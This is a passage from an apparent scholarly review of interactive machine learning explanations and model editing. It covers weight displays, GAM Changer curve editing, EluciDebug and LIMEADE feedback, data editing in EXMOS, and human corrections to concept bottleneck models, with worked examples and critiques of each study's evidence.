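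The chart of fifteen attributes helped people, even though eight weights had confused participants in the apartment experiments. One likely reason is that the chart had already multiplied each value by its weight and showed how close the total was to the next category, whereas participants who saw the apartment weights had to do the arithmetic in their heads. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether anyone could spot a bad admissions decision.

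### More say over the explanation

People who can change an applicant's details have more control than people shown fixed profiles, but they also get more information about the model. They can create a new case for each question they have, instead of seeing only the cases the designer picked. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show whether the control or the information explains the advantage of adjustable profiles.

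Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to separate the two in a laboratory study at Karlsruhe, reported in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026). The 64 participants, all students of technical subjects, had half an hour to work out how a classifier used five features labelled A to E. Only three of the features affected the result.

Participants in all three groups could choose any of ten data points and press a button, as often as they liked, to get ten *counterfactuals*, which are versions of the data point with small changes that reverse the model's output. The settings that produced the counterfactuals stayed fixed for one group and varied at random for another. The third group had sliders that could make each feature more or less likely to change, or exclude it. The sliders affected only the explanations, not the classifier.

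The group with sliders understood the classifier no better than the other groups. It scored 7.4 out of 10 on a test of which features mattered and what the model would predict, compared with 7.7 in each of the other groups, and the differences were not significant. Yet in total, its members opened data points and requested counterfactuals about twice as often as those with fixed settings. They also reported more frustration and mental effort, and rated their understanding at 3.1 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the fixed group. On average they used the sliders to exclude a third of the features, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to make the task manageable.

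The group that felt it understood the classifier best had therefore learned no more than the others, but this null result should be treated with some caution. Each group had only about 21 people, too few to detect a modest benefit, and scores were already so high that there was little room for improvement. Nearly half the participants studied computer science, so they were hardly typical of people who struggle to understand a black-box model. Everyone had access to the same information, but people with fixed settings asked for fewer counterfactuals and therefore saw less of it, which makes it more striking that they did just as well.

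The Karlsruhe study is also compatible with the findings of Cheng and colleagues. Their participants changed the inputs, whereas the Karlsruhe sliders controlled which examples the computer generated, and all three Karlsruhe groups got what-if examples of some kind. The result suggests that once people can get such examples, more control over how the computer produces them adds little, at least for a simple model. Researchers could test whether control over the inputs helps in itself by showing one participant a replay of the cases that another had chosen.

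### A what-if answer can look like advice

A refused loan applicant benefits from knowing that a clean payment record would have led to approval. A social worker who wants to protect a child needs to know what would make the child safer, but a what-if display can appear to answer that question when it does not.

Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Sibyl*, while working with 19 child-welfare screeners in a Colorado county. Screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse, and usually discuss each case for five to ten minutes. The county was introducing a model that used 461 features to predict how likely the authorities were to remove a child from home within two years, and gave the result as a risk score from 1 to 20. Sibyl added several displays to this score, including a "Sandbox" where screeners could change up to four facts about a case and see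 the new score.

Before the team built the Sandbox, screeners had asked for explanations of what could be changed about a child to reduce the risk. The model could not provide these because it had learned which facts tended to go together with removal in past cases, and a fact can go with removal without causing it. If a screener lowers the number of past referrals in the Sandbox and the score falls, that doesn't mean the child would be safer if the neighbours stopped reporting their concerns. One participant noticed that missing birth dates for two parents appeared as a factor that lowered the risk, and could not imagine that this was protective.

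The Sandbox also let users describe a child who could not exist, because the model stored age both as a number and as a series of age groups, and users could change one without changing the other. Zytek and colleagues fixed this by merging related factors, but changing the interface could not make the model's correlations causal.

Screeners warned that people might mistake the Sandbox for a guide to what they should do, and thought it would be more useful for reviewing past decisions. Zytek and colleagues write that what-if explanations made participants more likely to interpret the model as showing cause and effect. The risk is plausible, but they did not measure how often this happened or whether it changed a decision.

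In a later study, 13 screeners worked through case descriptions with simulated data, so the study could not show whether their decisions were right. They marked the Sandbox as helpful in 16.4% of case analyses and a list of each factor's contribution to the score in 91.8%. They never marked the ranking of factors by general importance to the model as helpful. Screeners wanted to know about the child in each case and showed almost no interest in how the model worked. They did not use the displays to correct the model's reasoning, and they tended to ignore the score when they thought it was wrong.

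### Dashboards that combine several explanations

Cálem, Moreira and Jorge (2024), in *Intelligent systems in healthcare*, reviewed 42 medical interfaces and found that most used the screeners' favourite display, which shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The results with medical experts were mixed, and users unfamiliar with machine learning often misunderstood these displays. Since different people seem to need different explanations, some designers now offer several at once.

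*IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) presents a dashboard that combines LIME and SHAP with Anchors, which explains a prediction with if-then rules, and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals. Users can switch between explanations, choose text, tables or charts, and select a view meant for developers, business users, regulators, operators or affected people, but they cannot change the model.

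Speckmann and colleagues interviewed three experts and four lay users after each had explored the dashboard. The participants responded very positively, and one lay user answered most of the exercise questions with no prior knowledge of the subject. One expert thought that lay users would need more context. Speckmann and colleagues also claim that the dashboard enables people to identify unwanted behaviour such as bias, but the interviews could not establish this because the study did not compare the dashboard with a simpler display or plant a fault for participants to find. The model classified iris flowers from four measurements, so participants had no reason to worry that a wrong answer would affect anyone.

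Kölmel and colleagues summarise other recent results, which are mixed. Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) reported, mainly from interviews and comments, that some interactive features overwhelmed people. Suffian and colleagues (2025) found that people understood a model better when they could respond to its counterfactuals than when they could only read them. Together with the Karlsruhe study, these findings give little reason to think that offering more choices is enough to improve a dashboard. They provide even less evidence about catching errors, because the Karlsruhe test measured understanding of the classifier and the IXAII interviews collected opinions.

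### Who benefits from seeing the weights

Showing people a model's parameters helps most with understanding how it reaches its outputs. People predict a model's outputs better when it has few weights, when a chart does the arithmetic, or when they can try out inputs. This is useful, particularly to someone who has to apply a simple rule in the field or wants to know what their score depends on.

Seeing a model's parameters can also help people catch its errors, but mainly when they examine the model as a whole. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw that their apartment-pricing model added $350,000 per bathroom, realised that it would overprice a small apartment with three bathrooms, and made one up as a test. Participants who could see the same number were less likely to correct the error than those who could not. The researchers had time to search for a weakness, while the participants were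 pricing one apartment after another.

A bank might therefore get more from showing the loan weights to an auditor than to every officer. The auditor could notice a weight with the wrong sign, or one on a fact the bank can't legally use. Officers have to catch mistakes in individual files, and the weights don't help with that. A warning about unusual files, or a rule that officers form their own view first, would probably help more.

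A display alone doesn't let either of them correct the model. An officer who spots a bad weight can disregard the score, as the Colorado screeners did, but the model will apply the same weight to the next applicant.

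## What happens when users can edit the model itself?

An auditor who finds a wrong sign among the loan weights needs a way to correct it. Researchers have built several tools for editing models, ranging from a small email sorter to a neural network. An edit stays in the model, so fixing a mistake once spares everybody from correcting it again, but a bad edit keeps affecting people the editor never thought about.

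### Correcting a model through its explanation

In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues suggested that people should be able to debug a trained model much as programmers debug code. The system explains a prediction, and the user tells the system what is wrong with it. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested the idea with EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball.

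EluciDebug relies on a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. The classifier gives each folder a score and predicts the folder with the higher one:

folder score = folder's share of the sorted messages × the probability of each word in the message, all multiplied together

It estimates how probable a word is in a folder from the messages already there:

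word probability = (times the word appears + its virtual count) / (the same sum for all words)

The virtual count is a small extra number, normally 1, that stops a single unfamiliar word from reducing the whole score to zero. EluciDebug also uses it to let people edit the model. A panel shows two bars for every word the classifier uses, one for each folder, and dragging a bar upwards raises the virtual count. Users can also add and remove words.

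Suppose the classifier knows only two words, "ice" and "season", and has equally many messages in each folder. The hockey messages contain "ice" once and "season" seven times. The baseball messages contain "ice" twice, because somebody wrote about a sore shoulder, and "season" six times. With virtual counts of 1, the probabilities are:

| Word | Hockey | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| "ice" | 2/10 = 0.20 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
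| "season" | 8/10 = 0.80 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

A new message about hockey contains each word once. Hockey scores 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and baseball scores 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, so the classifier gives hockey a 43% chance and picks the wrong folder. The user knows that "ice" suggests hockey and drags the word's hockey bar up, raising its virtual count from 1 to 7. This raises the probability of "ice" in the hockey folder to 8/16 = 0.50. Hockey now scores 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, which gives it a 54% chance, and the classifier moves the message to the right folder.

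The edit also affects "season", which the user didn't touch. The word probabilities in a folder have to add up to 1, so the probability of "season" in hockey falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The predicted chance that a message containing only "season" is about hockey then falls from 53% to 42%, so the message moves to baseball. Having just two words exaggerates this effect, because in a longer list each word has a smaller probability and raising one lowers the others less. EluciDebug at least makes such changes visible, with a grey background behind messages whose predicted folder has just changed and arrows marking rises and falls in confidence. Users can also undo as many steps as they like.

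An edit also has to take effect as the user made it. Stumpf, in *Making Human-Centred Machine Intelligence Intelligible*, describes pilot runs of an email sorter that blended the user's weight with its own. This could frustrate people because the program didn't seem to follow their instructions. EluciDebug avoids one version of this problem by raising the virtual counts as the folders fill up, so that a user's correction doesn't lose influence.

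### Fewer labels, better words

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to make the classifier as accurate as possible. The classifier started with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty participants used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, so they could only put messages in the right folder.

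People with the full program added 34.5 words on average and removed 8.2, including most of the ten the classifier had started with. They labelled 47 messages, compared with 182 in the other group. Their classifiers averaged an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the other group. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a folder's messages that the classifier finds with the share of the messages it puts there that belong there. Each action improved the classifier about twice as much as an action in the other group.

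The result reversed when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list. The group without explanations now scored 0.94 and the group with them 0.87. This retraining ignored the word edits and used only the labels, and the group without explanations had supplied almost four times as many. The best classifiers in the study therefore came from people who had seen no explanations and had labelled a lot of email. Editing words is worthwhile when labels are scarce, as they are for someone setting up a new folder, but the word tools may discourage people from labelling. Three people with the full program labelled nothing, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages.

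The group with explanations scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the classifier worked, and the other group scored 10.4. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious link to the topic. Neither group learned much about the effect of folder size, even though the full program displayed it in a bar graph.

The test overstates the gain in understanding because people who had used the full program could consult a display of word importance while answering, and the others could not. It shows that people can read such a display, which is useful, but not how much they remember without it. The two versions of the program also differed in both explanation and editing, so the study can't show which of these features helped people improve the classifier.

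### Editing a curve

The loan formula multiplies income by 0.8 whether the applicant is rich or poor. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight with a curve, so that an extra thousand pounds can matter a lot at the bottom of the scale and hardly at all at the top:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

For a yes-or-no prediction, g(y) is the log-odds, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that turns one feature into a number to add. Because the model only adds these numbers together, someone can inspect and change one curve without touching the rest. (Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of features.)

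Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a tool for editing these curves. It plots one curve at a time. The user draws a box around part of the curve and can drag that part up or down, level it with its neighbour, replace it with a straight line, force it to keep rising, or delete its effect.

The team used the tool with a physician on a model that predicts whether patients will die of pneumonia. The model's age curve showed risk dropping sharply after 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The data contained very few people of that age, and physicians saw no good evidence that they were at lower risk, so the team set that part of the curve to the level for slightly younger patients. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the tool, reports the same drop in two other kinds of model trained on these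 data, where it is harder to spot because neither has curves.

The model also predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Researchers suspect that hospitals had treated asthmatic patients earlier and more intensively, so more of them survived. If a hospital used this model to decide whom to admit, it might deny asthmatic patients the care that had kept their death rate low. The team deleted the effect, which raised asthma's contribution to the log-odds from −0.2 to 0.

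An expert can also tell which edits would make a model worse. In a second model, which predicted whether children needed treatment for sepsis, the risk curve fluctuated as breathing rate rose above normal. Replacing the curve with a straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a plateau at rates typical of children with mild asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to need sepsis treatment. The physician therefore chose a tool that only stops the curve from falling and changes it as little as possible.

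### The cases an editor doesn't have in mind

Suppose the bank's model has a curve that subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds of anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. An officer has seen it cause refusals for several new graduates with good salaries, so she raises that part of the curve to 0. Of the last 1,000 applicants, the edit turns 50 refusals into approvals. The numbers are invented, and they assume we know who would have repaid:

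| Applicants whose result changes | Number | Would repay | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New graduates | 20 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Seasonal workers | 30 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

The officer was right about the graduates, and her edit raises the model's accuracy over all 1,000 applicants by one percentage point. But 18 seasonal workers now get loans they cannot repay. She wasn't thinking of them, but her edit affects them too because the job-tenure curve treats everyone with the same tenure alike. If she had doubted only one graduate's refusal, she could have corrected that case without changing the curve.

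GAM Changer has several safeguards against this. Its accuracy figures update with every edit, and users can view them for all cases, for only those in the edited range, or for a category such as women. In the pneumonia model, levelling the curve for the oldest patients affected 28 of the 5,000 people in the sample and made the model wrongly predict death for two who had survived. Overall accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points, which anyone might overlook, but accuracy among the 28 fell by about seven percentage points.

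Another panel compares the people in the edited range with everyone else, and it showed that the 28 people in that range were disproportionately women. The tool also records every edit with a note explaining it, lets users restore earlier versions, and requires them to confirm each edit before saving the model. Stumpf describes a simpler aid in an interface for sorting pieces of text, a display of how many pieces each rule could affect.

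These safeguards depend on the data and on somebody looking at the right panel. The officer could discover the problem with seasonal workers only if the bank had recorded the type of work. The bank would also struggle to fill in the "would repay" column, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot guarantee that users won't introduce bias or deliberately manipulate predictions. One data scientist who tried the tool worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want", which is a reason to limit who may save an edit.

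### When the weights on screen are not the model's

Editing bars like EluciDebug's or curves like a GAM's would not work for a large neural network, because its users see only a surrogate. To pass users' changes on to the real model, Lee, Lo and colleagues (2020) proposed LIMEADE in *Explanation-Based Tuning of Opaque Machine Learners with Application to Paper Recommendation*. The method converts a user's comment on an explanation into new training examples, then retrains the model on them.

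Semantic Sanity is a website that recommends computer science papers. A neural network turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, and a small classifier uses the list to predict whether the user will want the paper. Readers can't interpret these numbers, so a simpler linear model approximates the recommendations using words and two-word phrases. The site displays four of these terms under each paper, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

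When a user gives "agents" a thumbs-up, LIMEADE finds the 100 papers in which the term is most prominent, averages their lists of numbers, and adds the result to the user's history as if it were a paper the user had liked. It then retrains the classifier. A thumbs-down works the same way, except that the made-up paper counts as disliked.

The made-up paper also has everything else those 100 papers have in common, so someone tired of the term "benchmark" may see less of whatever subjects people write benchmarks for. Lee and colleagues designed the general method to limit such effects by giving more weight to examples similar to the paper the user was reading. They point out that "BERT" refers to a language model in one field and a gene in another. However, the website took its 100 papers from the whole collection, so a click on a term applied well beyond the paper that prompted it.

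LIMEADE also exposed a conflict that Lee and colleagues call the explanation-action trade-off. The most faithful short explanation lists the terms that contributed most to the recommendation. Suppose they are "neural networks" (0.9), "networks" (0.8), "deep learning" (0.7) and "training" (0.6), with "proteins" (0.2) further down. The top four terms explain the recommendation well, but they are nearly interchangeable as controls, and a user who wants fewer papers on proteins has no term for that to click.

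Using the buttons makes the explanations more repetitive. A thumbs-up increases the weight of a term and related terms, so they take up more of the next explanations. In the logs of 300 users, those who made more changes tended to see fewer different terms on their first page, and the pattern was stronger when the site always showed the terms that contributed most to each recommendation. Lee and colleagues switched to a more varied selection, which gives people more terms to adjust but tells them less about why the site recommended a paper.

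The conflict arises because the same four terms serve as both the explanation and the controls. EluciDebug separates the two, with one panel explaining the current message and another listing every word the classifier uses. A full list works for a few dozen words, but not for the surrogate's 20,000 terms. A search box might be a better way for people to find a term to adjust.

In a study with 21 participants, LIMEADE improved ratings of control, trust and satisfaction, which don't show whether the recommendations got better.

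### Explanations with and without a way to respond

In *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, Renner (2020) varied explanation and feedback separately, which Kulesza and colleagues had not done. The task was again to sort emails about hockey and baseball. In the first experiment, 180 online participants reviewed 20 emails sorted by a poor classifier (76.5% accuracy). Half saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third could confirm or correct the folder, and a third told the classifier which three words to use.

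The classifier stayed the same throughout, and participants who gave feedback were told that their feedback would take effect afterwards. Their ratings therefore reflect the experience of giving feedback, not any improvement they saw.

Explanations made people more frustrated, less trusting and less willing to use the classifier, while being able to give feedback had the opposite effect. People who saw explanations but could not give feedback had the worst experience. Some of the distrust was warranted, because the classifier got a quarter of its emails wrong. In a second experiment, with a classifier that was 94.4% accurate, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration.

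More worryingly, 53% of people who could give no feedback in the first experiment predicted that the classifier would now correctly sort an email it had previously got wrong, though nobody had given it anything to learn from. Operators who believe that a model learns from its own mistakes may see little reason to report them.

Renner then applied the feedback to the poor classifier. Correcting folders raised its average accuracy to 83.6%, and suggesting words raised it to 86.2%. The comparison somewhat favours suggesting words, because those participants supplied about 60 words each while the others supplied 20 labels. Seeing explanations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

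This is close to the sixth group that the bank's experiment lacked, one with working controls but no view of the model. People didn't need to know which words the classifier was using, because they already knew which words have to do with hockey. About three quarters of the words they chose were not among the classifier's top three for that email. Explanations might help more on a less familiar task, or when people make several rounds of edits and need to see what each round did.

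In later studies, Renner let people edit topic models, which group documents by the words that tend to occur together. The studies identified two aspects of control, adherence (whether the model makes the change the user asked for) and stability (whether it leaves everything else alone). Participants disliked slow updates most, followed by poor adherence. They disagreed about instability, and some liked it when it turned up interesting information. That preference is reasonable for someone exploring a collection of documents, but a loan officer who edits one weight won't want the others to change unexpectedly.

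### Health workers who edited the data

Users can also change a model by editing its training data. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 people with experience in healthcare, most of them under 30, to improve a model that predicts diabetes. The training data came from 768 women and had known faults, such as implausible zeros. Participants could drop a feature, exclude patients outside a chosen range, or let the program repair problems it had found. The program then retrained the model, which had started at 80% accuracy, and showed the new accuracy.

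In a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, one group saw explanations of the data, such as its distribution and quality. A second saw explanations of the model, such as its most important features and rules that approximate its decisions. A third saw both and did best, with 16 of its 18 members improving the model. The paper reports success rates of 59.25% with data explanations and 40% with model explanations, but those groups had 25 and 27 members respectively, so the percentages match whole numbers of people only if they are swapped. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show which kind of explanation works better alone.

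The combined display also required more effort, and it didn't increase understanding or trust. Of 30 other health workers interviewed, 16 found explanations of the model alone insufficient or impossible to act on. One who had raised the accuracy said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". People can evidently improve a score by trial and error without learning much about the model.

Two limitations call for caution about the advantage of the combined display. The researchers excluded 22 of their 92 recruits for leaving questions unanswered or not completing the tasks, and the combined group ended up the smallest. If more people gave up on the heavier display, those who remained may have been unusually persistent. All participants also received explanations, so the study cannot show how many would have improved the model just by experimenting with the settings.

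### Do experts' edits make models better?

Participants in the diabetes study had 15 minutes to try different settings, saw the test accuracy after each attempt, and kept the settings with the highest figure. The researchers then judged them by that same figure. Anyone who tries enough settings will find one that suits the test patients by luck, so some of the improvement might disappear with new patients. To find out, researchers would need a second set of patients whose results the participants never saw.

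GAM Changer has a similar weakness. It lets users load a separate set of cases for checking edits, but in the sessions with physicians, Wang and colleagues loaded 5,000 cases from the training data. In the 2021 paper, they argue that almost any change to a fitted model will lower its accuracy on those cases, and that the edit for the oldest patients probably makes the model work better on new ones. That improvement is plausible for a part of the curve based on a few dozen people, but they did not test for it.

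Even a test on new cases can mislead when the records reflect past decisions. Suppose 5% of asthmatic pneumonia patients die when they get early intensive care, 15% would die without it, and the average for all patients is 10%. Deleting the effect of asthma raises the model's prediction for asthmatic patients from 5% to roughly 10%. The edited model will look less accurate on any records from the same hospitals, old or new, but its prediction is closer to the 15% risk without early intensive care, which is what matters for deciding who needs it. A bank that judged edits only by accuracy on past records would reject a similar correction.

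Agreement with expert knowledge isn't enough to settle the question, because an edited model will match the views of the expert who edited it, and other experts may disagree. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to examine a loan model in which the chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income. Five of them thought this made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five flattened the curve anyway, one because other features already covered experience and the other because the model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. Another of the five kept the rise but smoothed out the bumps, and another wanted to consult finance experts first.

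Some of these disagreements are about facts, which data might resolve, and others are about values. The physician who edited the sepsis model preferred false alarms to missed cases, so left some doubtful readings at high risk. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a prostate cancer model differently, because false alarms do more harm there. The same curve can need different edits depending on how the hospital will use the prediction, so it would help to record the reason for each edit, as GAM Changer allows.

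The evidence is strongest for simple tasks in which everyone agrees on the right answer, such as sorting emails about sport. For medical models, studies have shown that experts can find and remove patterns that look dangerous, but not yet that patients do better as a result. At the time of the study, a large hospital was due to adapt the edited sepsis model for its own use. A fair trial would run the original and edited models side by side on new patients. Physicians who had not made the edits would then review the cases where the two models disagree, without knowing which model made which prediction.

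## Does correcting a model's concepts improve decisions?

Editing a weight changes how a model treats everyone, whereas correcting a concept changes only the case in front of the user. Concept bottleneck models make such corrections possible by working in two stages. An encoder, g, detects named concepts in the input, and a predictor, f, computes the label from those concepts alone:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

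Here x is the input, such as a photograph, c is the list of concept values and y is the label. A user who disagrees with some of the values replaces them, which gives a corrected list c̃, and the model runs its second stage again:

ỹ = f(c̃)

The encoder itself stays the same, like the missed-payment detector in the loan example.

### One correction that changes the label

Suppose a model has to decide whether a photograph shows a Savannah sparrow or a Le Conte's sparrow. The encoder is a neural network that gives each of three concepts a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The predictor is a short formula like the bank's:

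z = −1.2 + 2.0 × striped chest + 1.0 × white throat − 1.5 × orange eyebrow

The model predicts "Savannah" if z is at least 0 and "Le Conte's" otherwise. The bird is in fact a Savannah sparrow. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Encoder's value | True value | z if the user corrects only this concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| White throat | 0.9 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Orange eyebrow | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |

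With the encoder's values, z is −0.4, which means a 40% chance of Savannah, so the model gives the wrong answer. A user who can see the stripes sets the first value to 1, which raises the chance to 80% and corrects the answer. The other two corrections are equally accurate, but neither is enough to change the answer.

The user only has to look at the bird's chest to do this, and doesn't need to understand the formula. But the encoder is still a black box, so she can see that it missed the stripes but can't find out why.

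### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

A concept's name describes what the designers wanted the encoder to detect, but its value can also carry other information that helps the predictor, an effect researchers call *leakage*.

Suppose the designers of another sparrow model trained both stages together, and most of the Le Conte's sparrows in their photographs were sitting in tall grass. The encoder has learned to give a white throat a value of 0.95 on open ground but only 0.6 in grass. The predictor relies on that difference. Leaving the other concepts aside, it computes

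z = −8 + 10 × white throat

A new photograph shows a Le Conte's sparrow in tall grass, and this one does have a white throat. The encoder's value is 0.6, so z is −2, the chance of Savannah is 12%, and the model identifies the bird correctly. The user sees the white throat and raises the value to 1. This raises z to 2 and the chance of Savannah to 88%, so the model misidentifies the bird. Her correction was accurate, but it removed the information about the grass that the encoder's value had carried.

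Designers can limit leakage by training the two stages separately and passing only 0s and 1s from the first to the second, so that a white throat counts the same wherever the bird is sitting. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, note that this makes a model much more resistant to leakage but considerably less accurate. They propose replacing the list of concepts with written captions, so that the second stage receives only words.

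Leakage is also easier with many concepts. According to *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a large enough concept layer can support accurate predictions even if its weights are random, because the predictor can recover what it needs from meaningless numbers. Users would then learn nothing about how the model works from the concept names on the screen.

To find out how much leakage matters, researchers need to know the true value of every concept, which real datasets seldom provide. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, "Glorps" and "Drents", and set the rule that determines a robot's type. In one test they labelled the concepts in the training data with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, instead of using the true labels. The trained model classified 71.9%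 of robots correctly. When the researchers corrected the value of at most one concept per robot, accuracy fell to 60.8%. With no limit on corrections it fell to 53.6%, not much better than guessing.

They then rounded the encoder's own values to 0 or 1, so a value of 0.7 became 1, for instance. This added no new information about the concept, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so the harm came mostly from losing the information in the decimals. They found the same pattern on two real datasets.

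This is a serious problem for designers who want to save money by having a machine label the concepts. The interface would look the same as one built on careful human labels, but accurate corrections from users would make the model perform worse.

### How many corrections, and which ones?

Checking concepts takes time, so researchers often set an *intervention budget*, the most concepts a user may correct in each case. Skirzyński and colleagues tested several budgets on a robot model trained with the right seven concepts and true labels. They simulated one user who was always right and another who was right about each concept 80% of the time.

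| Corrections allowed per robot | Accuracy with a perfect user | Accuracy with a user who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| No limit | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The perfect user achieved almost all of the improvement with one correction. The fallible user also did best with one, but lost more than half of the gain when corrections were unlimited, because the simulated user's answer replaces the encoder's even when it is worse. An interface that asks people to check everything can therefore do worse than one that asks a single good question. An ordinary neural network without concepts classified 88% of the robots correctly, so the fallible user barely beat it with one correction and fell behind it with more.

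A small budget works only if the question is well chosen. One policy is to ask about a concept that would change the label if its value were different. For the first sparrow, only the striped chest would, even though the encoder was fairly confident that there were no stripes. Skirzyński and colleagues used a policy of this kind. In this case it works better than asking about the concept whose value is closest to 0.5, where the encoder is least certain. That concept is the eyebrow, at 0.2, and correcting it would leave the label wrong.

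To make up for an encoder's weaknesses, a user also has to be accurate on the concepts the encoder gets wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues asked a language model to correct the robots' concepts from the pictures. It was right about 80% of the time, as accurate overall as the simulated expert, but its answers recovered only 11% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring, compared with 42% for the expert's. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, where it did no better than chance. The encoder was equally bad at detecting knees, so this concept needed correcting most often.

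Allowing more corrections does not help if the relevant concept is missing from the list. In another test, the list contained six types of robot foot, but 40% of the test robots had foot types that were not on it. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

Designers can also remove the benefit of corrections by accident. In one robot classification task, having knees made a robot less likely to belong to one of the types. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined a designer who didn't know this and stopped the model from giving knees a negative weight, so training set the weight to zero. Accuracy before any corrections went up, because the model no longer relied on the encoder's unreliable predictions about knees. But correcting every concept now added only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 without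 the restriction, so the restricted model ended up less accurate. A bank that compared two such models only before users had made corrections would choose the one that is less accurate after them.

When a model decides most cases alone and people check the rest, a larger budget can also cost more effort than it saves. Skirzyński and colleagues had a model check whether completed Sudoku boards were valid, using one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The model decided a board only if it could meet a target of 99% accuracy, and passed the others to a simulated human. They measured

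work saved = share of boards the model decides − average share of concepts a human checks

With blurry images, the model decided 58.8% of boards unaided, 70.6% when the human could check up to three concepts per deferred board, and 88.5% with no limit. After subtracting the work of checking, the work saved was 66.6% whether or not checks were limited, because the extra checks took as much work as they avoided.

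### What changes when real people make the corrections

Koh and colleagues, who introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, used simulated corrections to show that the models become more accurate when given true concept values. A simulated user answers every question, either knows the true values or errs at a fixed rate, and leaves the final decision to the model. Real users may ignore the controls or use them to experiment, and they usually make the final decision themselves.

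In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had real people correct a model's concepts. In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten skin images as malignant melanoma (a cancer) or seborrhoeic keratosis (a benign growth). The model showed its diagnosis and 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider. Half of the participants also saw a map of which parts of the image mattered for each concept.

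Seven of the 12 used the sliders, making 93 changes in all, but only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. About half of the 93 looked like corrections of errors and the rest like experiments. The changes generally brought the concept values closer to the truth, but the model's diagnoses did not become more accurate. Furby and colleagues conclude that the concepts people choose to correct are often not the ones that affect the predictor's output.

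Doctors who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't (p = 0.46). Both groups did better than the model, which was right about 70% of these images. But nobody worked without the model, so the doctors might have done just as well alone.

Furby and colleagues also argue that the sliders helped people trust the model to the right degree. On images where participants changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time, close to its accuracy of 70%. On the other images, they agreed 82% of the time. But as the loan officer example showed, an agreement rate is weak evidence of appropriate reliance. Participants may also have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the model.

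The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. One version of the model was 98.9% accurate, and the other was 81.3% accurate because the researchers had trained it partly on cards of a different design. For each version, one group saw only the suggested move and another also saw the concepts, such as the total of the player's cards. Two more groups had sliders, and one of these also had a map of the image.

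Seeing the concepts raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the less accurate one (p = 0.042 for the two together). Of the 52 people who had sliders, 23 used them, and they were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't (p = 0.195). With the less accurate model and no maps, slider users made 84.3% good moves and non-users made 75.7%. With the accurate model, slider users did slightly worse than non-users. That would make sense if correcting concepts helps only when they are wrong, but each group had only 13 people before it was split by slider use.

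These results have other limitations. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. The sliders let people set a yes-or-no concept to 0.6, and it isn't clear what that means. The dermatologists had no patient history and only one image of each case. The expert study gave every participant sliders, so it could not compare adjustable concepts with fixed ones.

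### Phishing emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger experiments, with 705 participants after exclusions. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the second, 342 judged whether photographs showed Savannah or Le Conte's sparrows.

The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. The first worked without support, the second saw only the model's label, and the third saw the label and six concepts, shown as boxes coloured blue or grey. The fourth saw the same display and could click the boxes to change them and see whether the label changed. This is the design proposed earlier for the bank's officers, without the group that had dummy controls. Each participant made the final decision on ten items and got no feedback on their answers. The model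 had classified eight of the items correctly and two wrongly.

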